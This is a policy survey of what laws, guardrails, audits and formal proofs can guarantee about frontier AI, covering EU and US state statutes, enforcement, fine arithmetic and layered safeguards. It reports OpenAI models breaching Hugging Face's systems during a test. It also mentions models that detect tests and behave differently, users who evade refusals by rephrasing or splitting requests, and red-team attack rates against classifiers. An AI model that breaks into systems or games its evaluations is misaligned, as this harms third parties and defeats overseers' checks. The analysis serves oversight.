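# Rules, guardrails, audits and formal verification: what each can and cannot guarantee about advanced AI

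## What counts as a guarantee about an AI system

Governments and AI companies rely on four kinds of tool to keep very capable AI systems safe. Rules are laws, treaties and formal commitments that oblige a company or a state to act in a certain way. Guardrails are technical measures, in or around an AI system, that prevent behaviour its developer does not want. In an audit, independent examiners check a company's safety claims and practices using information the public cannot see. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. The claims that a system is "regulated", "safeguarded", "audited" or "proved safe" rest on different evidence and fail in different ways.

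### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model whose results across a wide range of capability tests are at most a year behind those of the best models.

Such a model is a neural network, made of a very large number of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change.

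*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science, divides AI development into six stages. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the process uses. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Lawmakers and treaty designers can base rules on compute because anyone can in principle count operations and a large run needs a great deal of hardware. A compute threshold is the amount of training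 compute above which a rule applies.

Post-training then makes the raw model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not, alternating this with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Next they combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, web access and filters for harmful content, to form a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built from several models. A system with tools, memory and a goal can also work as an agent, which carries out many steps with little human supervision. Developers then deploy the system to their own staff or to the public, and continue to monitor and update it.

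A language model's behaviour comes from training, not from instructions that engineers write line by line. An engineer can point to the instruction in a bank's software that refuses a withdrawal above the limit, but no such instruction makes a language model refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen. That refusal is a pattern spread across the model's weights, and Bengio and colleagues describe the inner workings of models as still poorly understood. An inspector with full access to the code therefore cannot tell from reading it whether the model will refuse.

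The system that a guarantee covers also keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues point out that a system can behave quite differently, even with the same weights, after the company relaxes a filter, switches on a new tool or sends some users' requests to another model. They call this configuration drift and think it can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks.

### The five parts of a guarantee

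Engineers in other fields have long had to state precisely what they are promising. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international vocabulary standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property. It must include limits on the property's value, on the uncertainty, on how long the claim applies and under what conditions. The statement "our model is safe" meets almost none of these requirements.

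A guarantee has five parts: the claim, its scope, its assumptions, the confidence it deserves, and what follows if it is false. An example from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) shows how these parts fit together. A self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in, and its maker infers that it fails less than once in a million miles.

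- **Claim:** the failure rate is below one per million miles.
- **Scope:** this car, with this software, in the same operating conditions as the test.
- **Assumptions:** among others, that people go on driving as they did during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and then the inference may no longer hold.
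- **Confidence:** some, though a single clean run of that length is weaker support than it sounds, for statistical reasons that apply to all testing.
- **If it is false:** people may be hurt, and somebody has to recall the car and pay for the damage.

Of the five, assumptions are the easiest to leave out when an engineer's file is turned into a press release. In the ISO vocabulary, an argument is valid if its conclusion would have to be true whenever its premises are, and sound only if those premises are in fact true. An argument about a car's behavior can therefore be valid but unsound if it assumes yesterday's traffic and the traffic has since changed.

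The more heavily people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds they need for relying on it. A few days of testing may be plenty for a tool that suggests film titles, but it is very little for a system that might help someone cause an epidemic. It also matters who is harmed by a false guarantee, because a company that loses nothing when its promise fails has less reason to check it.

Safety engineers gather all this into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators formally introduced the method for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying it to frontier AI. The standard definition ties the argument to a given application and operating environment, so a safety case for a chatbot does not cover the same model working as an agent in a laboratory.

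### Four things a claim can be about

Claims about AI safety also differ in subject. They may concern what a company did, how an AI model behaved in testing, how a system behaves within a mathematical model, or whether a state kept an agreement. The example claims in the table are invented.

| Object of the claim | Example | Tools that address it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's conduct | The developer ran the required tests before release | Rules create the duty; auditors check whether the company met it |
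| A model's behaviour in tests | The system refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests | Guardrails change the behaviour; evaluations measure it; auditors may repeat the measurement |
| A system's behaviour under a mathematical model | No modelled input takes the controller out of its safe region | Formal verification |
| A state's compliance | No data centre in the country trained a model above the agreed limit | Rules between states create the duty; treaty verification checks it |

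Rules and guardrails are meant to influence what developers and AI systems do, while audits and proofs are meant to establish facts about them. Passing a law does not show that anyone obeys it, and installing a filter does not show that it catches what it should. A reader who is told that a system is "regulated" or "safeguarded" therefore still needs separate evidence of whether those measures work.

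­Many misleading guarantees come from evidence about one object standing in for another.

Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that controls its flagship product well but not an internal tool with broader permissions. An accurate audit of the product can still mislead outsiders about the company.

### Evaluation, audit and the meanings of "verification"

An evaluation is a test that runs a model on chosen tasks and records what it does. Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation behind it. They use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for its training compute. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, independent examiners with deep access to non-public information verify the company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices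 against relevant standards. An exercise that lacks this independence or access may still be useful, but it does not meet their definition.

Formal verification, by contrast, produces a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues describe three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does not. The certificate holds only relative to the world model, so if the model leaves out a way the system could cause harm, the proof does not cover it.

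Diplomats use "verification" in a third sense. A panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007) described it as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, divides the process into three phases: monitoring, technical analysis and a judgement on compliance. The judgement is often partly political, and the 2007 panel left final responsibility for it with states, even where an international body does the checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) accordingly describes AI treaty verification as giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. This is a much weaker guarantee than a proof, though it may be enough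 for an agreement to survive.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two jobs that verifiers of an AI treaty would have. The first is to check that declared compute, meaning the AI chips a state or company has reported, was used as reported. The second is to look for undeclared compute, because even a perfect check of every declared data centre gives no protection against a hidden one.

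A single project can involve more than one sense of "verified". Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. At the highest level, auditors would use formally verified logging software to give "treaty-grade" confirmation of a company's risks. Brundage and colleagues say this level is not yet feasible. When a company or a minister announces that something "has been verified", it is sensible to ask who checked which claim and how.

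### One sentence and four tools

An assurance that a model will not help build a biological weapon is the kind the public would most like to have, but developers have found it hard to give. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons.

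The sentence needs to be more precise before any tool can support it. "This model" might mean the bare weights or the product with its filters. "Help" is even less clear, since a biology textbook also helps a little. One solution is to compare what a person could do with the model to what they could already do without it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe safety levels from Anthropic, an AI company, under which dangerous information counts for less if it adds nothing significant to what search engines or textbooks offer.

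**A law** would have to apply to this developer and this model, impose a duty that reduces the danger, and give some authority the means to notice a breach and penalize it. Baker and colleagues offer a sample rule: developers must test how much a new model increases access to weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. A company that complies in full has run the tests and acted on the results. But Baker and colleagues say that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show whether the tests capture the danger.

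**A guardrail** would have to block every request whose answer would give real help, including disguised ones. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a question or breaking it into smaller steps. The guardrail would also have to run wherever the model does. A filter on a company's servers has no effect on a stolen copy of the weights, and users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards more easily. It must also allow ordinary biology questions, or customers will press the developer to loosen it.

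**An audit** would have to show that the safeguards exist, that they work in the version people use, and that the company has no riskier version elsewhere. At the lowest level of auditing that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors could test the system through the company's interface for a few weeks, with the ability to switch safety filters on and off. This can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not abilities that take sophisticated effort to elicit, systems the company did not disclose, or deliberate concealment. Auditors with more time and access could narrow those gaps, but their finding would still need an expiry condition, because the company will change the system.

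**A proof** would need a formal definition of "help" and a world model covering what people do with the answers. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the similar aim of a chatbot that never gives harmful advice, which they acknowledge is difficult. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Theorems also show that no general procedure can decide every question of this kind about every program.

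A more promising proposal is to prove something narrower. For example, a DNA synthesiser, which makes genetic material to order, could be proven not to make certain pathogens. The specification would be a rule for rejecting dangerous sequences, and the world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. This is still hard science, but it is a far smaller problem than modelling everything a chatbot's users might do. The proof would establish that the synthesiser will not produce certain sequences, whatever a language model has told the person ordering them. It would not cover the language model itself or synthesisers without the safeguard.

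Evidence could support a version of the original sentence that promises much less, such as "In three weeks of tests, the model as released in March, with its current filters, gave novices no measurable help beyond what a search engine gave them. This finding no longer holds once the developer changes the model or the filters."

Each of these tasks gets harder as models become more capable and act with less supervision. A more capable model can provide more information that people could misuse, so each request that gets past a guardrail can do more damage. An agent can spread a harmful project over hundreds of steps that each look innocent. Tests lose much of their value if the model can detect them and behave differently. A proof needs a world model of everything the system can affect, and that world model grows with every tool the developer connects. Legislators have to set legal duties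 for abilities that nobody has yet seen, and auditors have to follow systems that companies may use internally long before selling them. Governments also have more to gain from breaking an international agreement to limit the technology as it becomes more powerful.

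## Laws and pledges that bind AI developers

We can judge what a rule guarantees by asking whom it covers, what it requires of them, how the authorities would notice a breach, and what they can do about one. Four statutes deal directly with the developers of frontier models. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) already apply, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers also have less binding commitments, including their own safety policies, which they can usually change or abandon.

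### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Under the Act's scope article, these rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. The article appears in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke that marks the amendments of July 2026.

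Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties make a model easier to examine, but they do little to limit what it can do.

The heavier duties in Article 55 apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer that reaches this threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model does not carry the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and must assess and mitigate the risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and tampering, and report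 serious incidents "without undue delay".

"Mitigate" is the most important of these verbs, but the Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough. A company can follow an approved code of practice that fills in the detail. A company that follows neither such a code nor a harmonised European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The Commission then decides whether those means are adequate.

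The AI Office, a part of the Commission, handles enforcement. Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information. If the answers leave doubts, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model. Under Article 93 it can require a company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a company for withholding information, giving misleading answers or denying evaluators access to a model.

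### Three state laws on one template

The American state laws share most of their definitions. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two thresholds.

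All three laws target "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Information that people could find in similar form elsewhere does not count.

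A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages these risks, and must follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks from models it uses internally. With each new model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use to the state, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Illinois will begin requiring both a framework and annual independent audits in 2028.

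| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations (presumption of systemic risk) | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
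| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline in Article 55 | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 2028 |

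The states depend heavily on what people choose to tell them. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports from developers and the public, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a data centre or test a model. The act also forbids retaliation against "covered employees" who report a serious danger or a violation, but it defines them as staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who finds a problem has to rely on general labour law. New York goes further in one respect, by creating a dedicated office, funded by large developers, that can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

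Only a state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable for them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted Illinois law has the same $1 million and $3 million penalty limits as New York's. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have to publish a basic transparency report, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses would not apply if it failed to do so.

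### Rules that companies write for themselves

The state laws mainly require a company to follow a safety framework it wrote itself. The major developers were publishing such frameworks before any law required them, as the California legislature acknowledged in its findings. A typical framework names some dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model crosses it. On its own, this commitment is a promise the company can withdraw. SB 53 gives it some legal force, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty.

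The company can still change the framework. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose a framework forbids releasing any model that passes a certain test of hacking skill until new safeguards are ready, and a new model passes a week before its launch. As the act is worded, the company could raise the threshold, launch the model and explain the change three weeks later, and it would still have complied with the framework in force on launch day.

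The act also sets no minimum level of safety for any of the ten subjects. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's wording is "approaches". A company that wants to loosen its rules must justify the change publicly, and the main restraint is the embarrassment of doing so. This may strongly deter a company that markets itself as careful but have very little effect on others.

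The ban on false statements may prove more useful than the framework duty. All three laws prohibit a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could cover a blog post or a chief executive's speech, because it is not limited to official filings.

No statute backs the White House accord of 29 September 2026. An accord covers only those who join it, and no agency can fine a company for breaking one unless a contract or another law gives it that power. The government can still apply pressure in other ways, such as buying from a competitor. A pledge can also gain legal force indirectly. The false-statement clause in SB 53 could apply if a large developer publicly claims to be keeping a promise about catastrophic risk when it is not, but not if the developer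 openly abandons the promise, because that involves no false statement.

### The first months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes them from the viewpoint of a lawyer who represents such providers. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models. These channels could matter a good deal because the office is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people.

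The first hard case arose just before those powers began, in July 2026, when OpenAI models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, during a test. Regulators appear to have relied on OpenAI to tell them. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a short Chinese news report, states that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had a comparable incident, each disclosed what had happened over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

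Would the law have forced OpenAI to report the breach if it had preferred to stay silent? SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time, and it recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
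- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring.

On the most natural reading, a break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion falls outside the first three. The fourth might apply, but only if the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer could contest each condition. A model can therefore break into another company's computers without its developer having a clear duty to tell California. New York and Illinois have shorter deadlines, but they copied the definition, so theduty to report is just as unclear there.

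Outsiders also cannot easily find out whether a company has reported anything, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require a report but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. This matters more for AI than for a collapsed bridge because an AI system's configuration can change after the incident, a problem known as configuration drift. Without preserved logs and a record of the exact configuration, an investigator who arrives a month later may be looking at a different system.

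Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act's scope article refers to companies that place models on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act therefore applies more clearly to a model that a company already sells in the EU than to one that has never left the laboratory. If the narrower reading wins, the Act will apply least to a developer's newest and least understood models.

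In early December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It could open formal probes that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Act thus lets a regulator ask questions that a company cannot safely ignore, which the state laws barely attempt. It is not yet clear how quickly companies change their behaviour in response.

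### When a fine deters

A company that thinks only about money will obey a rule if breaking it costs more than it brings in. In its simplest form the condition is:

*probability of detection × penalty > gain from the breach*

A developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion would face a maximum EU fine of 3% of that, or $1.5 billion. If the company puts the chance of detection at 20%, the expected fine is $0.3 billion. If skipping a required evaluation lets it release a model a month early, and this adds a tenth to a month's sales of about $4.2 billion, it gains roughly $0.42 billion, which is more than the expected fine. The breach would stop being profitable only if the chance of detection rose to about 28%.

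If the penalty is capped at $1 million, the expected cost of the same breach is $200,000. A company with this turnover takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Even certain detection would not deter the company, because it would pay $1 million and keep the other $419 million.

The EU fine is large enough to matter, so the most useful improvement there would be to catch more breaches, through more staff, more whistleblowers or regular access to models. In the American states, better detection adds little until legislators raise the cap on fines.

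The state caps apply to each violation, and the acts do not specify how to count violations. If a California court treated every day of a year-long breach as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $365 million.

Legislators considered larger penalties. Before it was amended, New York's act had limits ten times as high as today's, at $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for any after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of computing, according to the law firm ZwillGen. At a rate of 10%, for example, the developer of a model that cost $1 billion to train could have faced a $100 million penalty.

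The simple formula leaves out several factors. The Commission may impose less than the 3% maximum. The percentage also applies to the preceding year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If our developer had turned over only $20 billion the year before, it could owe at most $0.6 billion. But an order to withdraw a model could cost more than any fine. If a fifth of the company's sales came from the EU, each week off that market would cost it about $190 million. Being caught can also bring lawsuits, lost customers and angry employees, and many managers obey the law without weighing these consequences at all. Under a $1 million cap, though, compliance depends almost entirely on those other motives.

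### Harms larger than the company

Fines and damages cannot take more from a company than it has, whatever percentage the law sets. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. If a safeguard that removes the risk costs $3 billion, society would clearly want the company to buy it. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $1 billion in expected payments. It therefore has a financial reason to go without the safeguard, even if a court would certainly find it liable for all the harm. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Doubling the fine would not change the company's incentive, because it could not have paid the original one.

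One response is a law requiring our developer to carry **insurance** for $500 billion of harm. An insurer that could see whether the safeguard was in place would charge about $5 billion more without it, so the developer would save money by spending the $3 billion on the safeguard. This works only if the insurer can tell a dangerous model from a safe one and can pay out $500 billion if it has to. Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and there are none for AI catastrophes. A government would probably have to back the policy, which would shift much of the risk back to taxpayers.

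**Licensing** takes effect before any harm occurs. An authority decides whether a company may develop frontier models and can revoke its permission, so the company risks its future business as well as its present assets. Acts in New York and Illinois require registration instead. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement, and the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day. The statement contains names, addresses, owners and contact details, and neither act provides for refusing one because a model is dangerous.

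**Prior approval** would go furthest, because a regulator would examine each model before the company could release it. Its effectiveness would depend heavily on the quality of the tests and the regulator's ability to run them, rather than on the size of the company's assets. Delays would also hold back models that turned out to be harmless. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so an approval scheme that began at release would have come too late to prevent it. To prevent that kind of accident, the regulator would have to approve training or internal use, and would need to know about models that the company has not announced.

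There is a strong case for acting before harms on this scale occur, because penalties afterward cannot supply the missing incentive. It is less clear that any regulator could do this well yet. A careless approval might even make things worse by giving the public a reason to trust a model that nobody had properly understood.

### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

All four laws use training compute to help decide which developers they cover. Compute is a practical measure because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and the amount does not depend on anyone's opinion of how dangerous the model is. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, taking into account whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

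The public cares about what a model can do, and compute is only loosely tied to that. The link also weakens over time. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2027 and about 3 × 10²⁵ in 2028, well below the state threshold. By 2030 it would fall below the European threshold too, but a model with that ability would be no less dangerous. In its findings, the California legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

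Other gaps come from how the state laws count compute. They include the original training run and later fine-tuning or other material changes. They do not mention the compute a larger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one, although this is a common way to transfer abilities between models. They also leave out the compute a model uses while answering, which can improve its results considerably. Under SB 53, a firm that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model does not become a frontier developer unless it used enough compute itself. The definition covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes a specialised model for designing proteins, whatever its size.

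The European approach handles these problems better, at least in principle. Exceeding 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption that a model is covered, so a developer can contest it, and the Commission can also bring in a smaller model. But these case-by-case decisions take staff and time, and companies can challenge them in court.

Compute thresholds are a crude measure of risk, and how much that matters depends on what the law requires once a model crosses one. For the developer of a harmless model, publishing a safety report is a small burden, but waiting six months for a licence is a large one. A compute threshold is a sensible way to decide whose models deserve a closer look, but falling below it does not show that a model is safe.

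### The dispute over transparency

The American state laws mostly require companies to disclose things, a choice legislators made deliberately. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the fullest defence of this approach. It says that legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It also lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own methods while the state checks their claims.

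This argument has some merit. If a legislature had fixed a list of compulsory tests in 2023, companies would now have to run many useless ones. Light duties are also easier to pass and easier for other legislatures to copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in all of them. Once a company has put its safety claims in writing, employees, journalists and prosecutors can also hold it to them.

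Critics can point to the requirements that legislators dropped. SB 1047 would have required safety procedures before training, the ability to shut a model down completely, annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. SB 53 contains none of these. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature first sent to Governor Kathy Hochul prohibited developers from releasing a model they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended act has no such prohibition. Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair complaint about the word "unreasonable", but without the prohibition, a developer in New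 York can conclude that its model is dangerous, summarise that conclusion accurately in its transparency report and still release the model, provided its own framework allows it.

The "verify" half of the bargain is also weak so far. The state receives summaries written by the company, which may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, and the definition of a reportable incident could miss a case like the Hugging Face breach. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers concede part of this, and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Europe's legal powers are much stronger, and the argument there is about whether officials will use them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups are urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

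A law that starts with transparency makes most sense as a first stage, and its value then depends on whether the second stage arrives in time. A modest reporting law is reasonable if the worst risks are a decade away, but a poor choice if they are two or three years away, because the evidence will come in slowly. California's first public summary of incidents is due in 2027, New York's in 2028, and Illinois's by 1 January 2029.

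## Guardrails built into AI systems

The stronger safeguards that companies promise for dangerous models in their safety frameworks are mostly guardrails. Developers install several because each acts on different information and sometimes fails.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find a flaw in a hospital's booking software and write a program that exploits it. The same request, word for word, could come from a security tester working for the hospital or from a criminal who plans to lock its records and demand a ransom.

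### What the model knows and what it refuses

The earliest guardrail is applied before training, when a developer can remove material on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model learns less about it. This filtering cannot distinguish between users, so it makes the model less helpful to security testers and criminals alike. Its advantage is that users cannot extract knowledge the model lacks, however they word their requests. However, skills overlap, and a model that programs very well can work out a good deal about hacking from general principles.

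Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and practice tasks but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the removal. The removal doubled the failure rate, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which scored 33% according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

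Filtering may work better where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from other knowledge. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a study of open-weight protein-design models. It found that filtering was effective and selective in these models, but that the effect might not last if someone trained them further.

As the next layer, developers use post-training to teach the model to refuse some requests. The model can use the whole conversation to decide whether to refuse, and this adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer. It can turn the criminal away or steer the tester towards a safer version of the task, but it has to infer the user's purpose from the text alone.

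Refusal training is much less effective against people determined to get round it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study by Anthropic, measured how much each layer of protection contributed on prompts from testers who were trying to extract harmful answers. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of these prompts, and safety training lowered this only to about 14%. Because the prompts were designed to break the system, the result is weak evidence of how often the model refuses someone who simply asks.

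British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with either exploit development or offensive hacking.

### Filters on questions and answers

A classifier is a separate AI model, usually smaller than the main one, that scores how likely a request or answer is to be harmful. An input classifier reads the request, while an output classifier reads the answer as the main model produces it and can cut it off partway. In the 2025 Anthropic study, adding an input classifier reduced the attackers' success rate from about 14% to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

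Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to reduce both problems. In the final design, a detector called a probe, which needs very little computing power, monitors numbers that the main model already computes while it writes an answer. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

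Testers then tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. They compared four designs.

| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
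|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design certainly costs less than the older one, but it is less certain that it is stronger. At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities. Even if the final design were no better, testers would have had roughly a one in eight chance of finding at most one.

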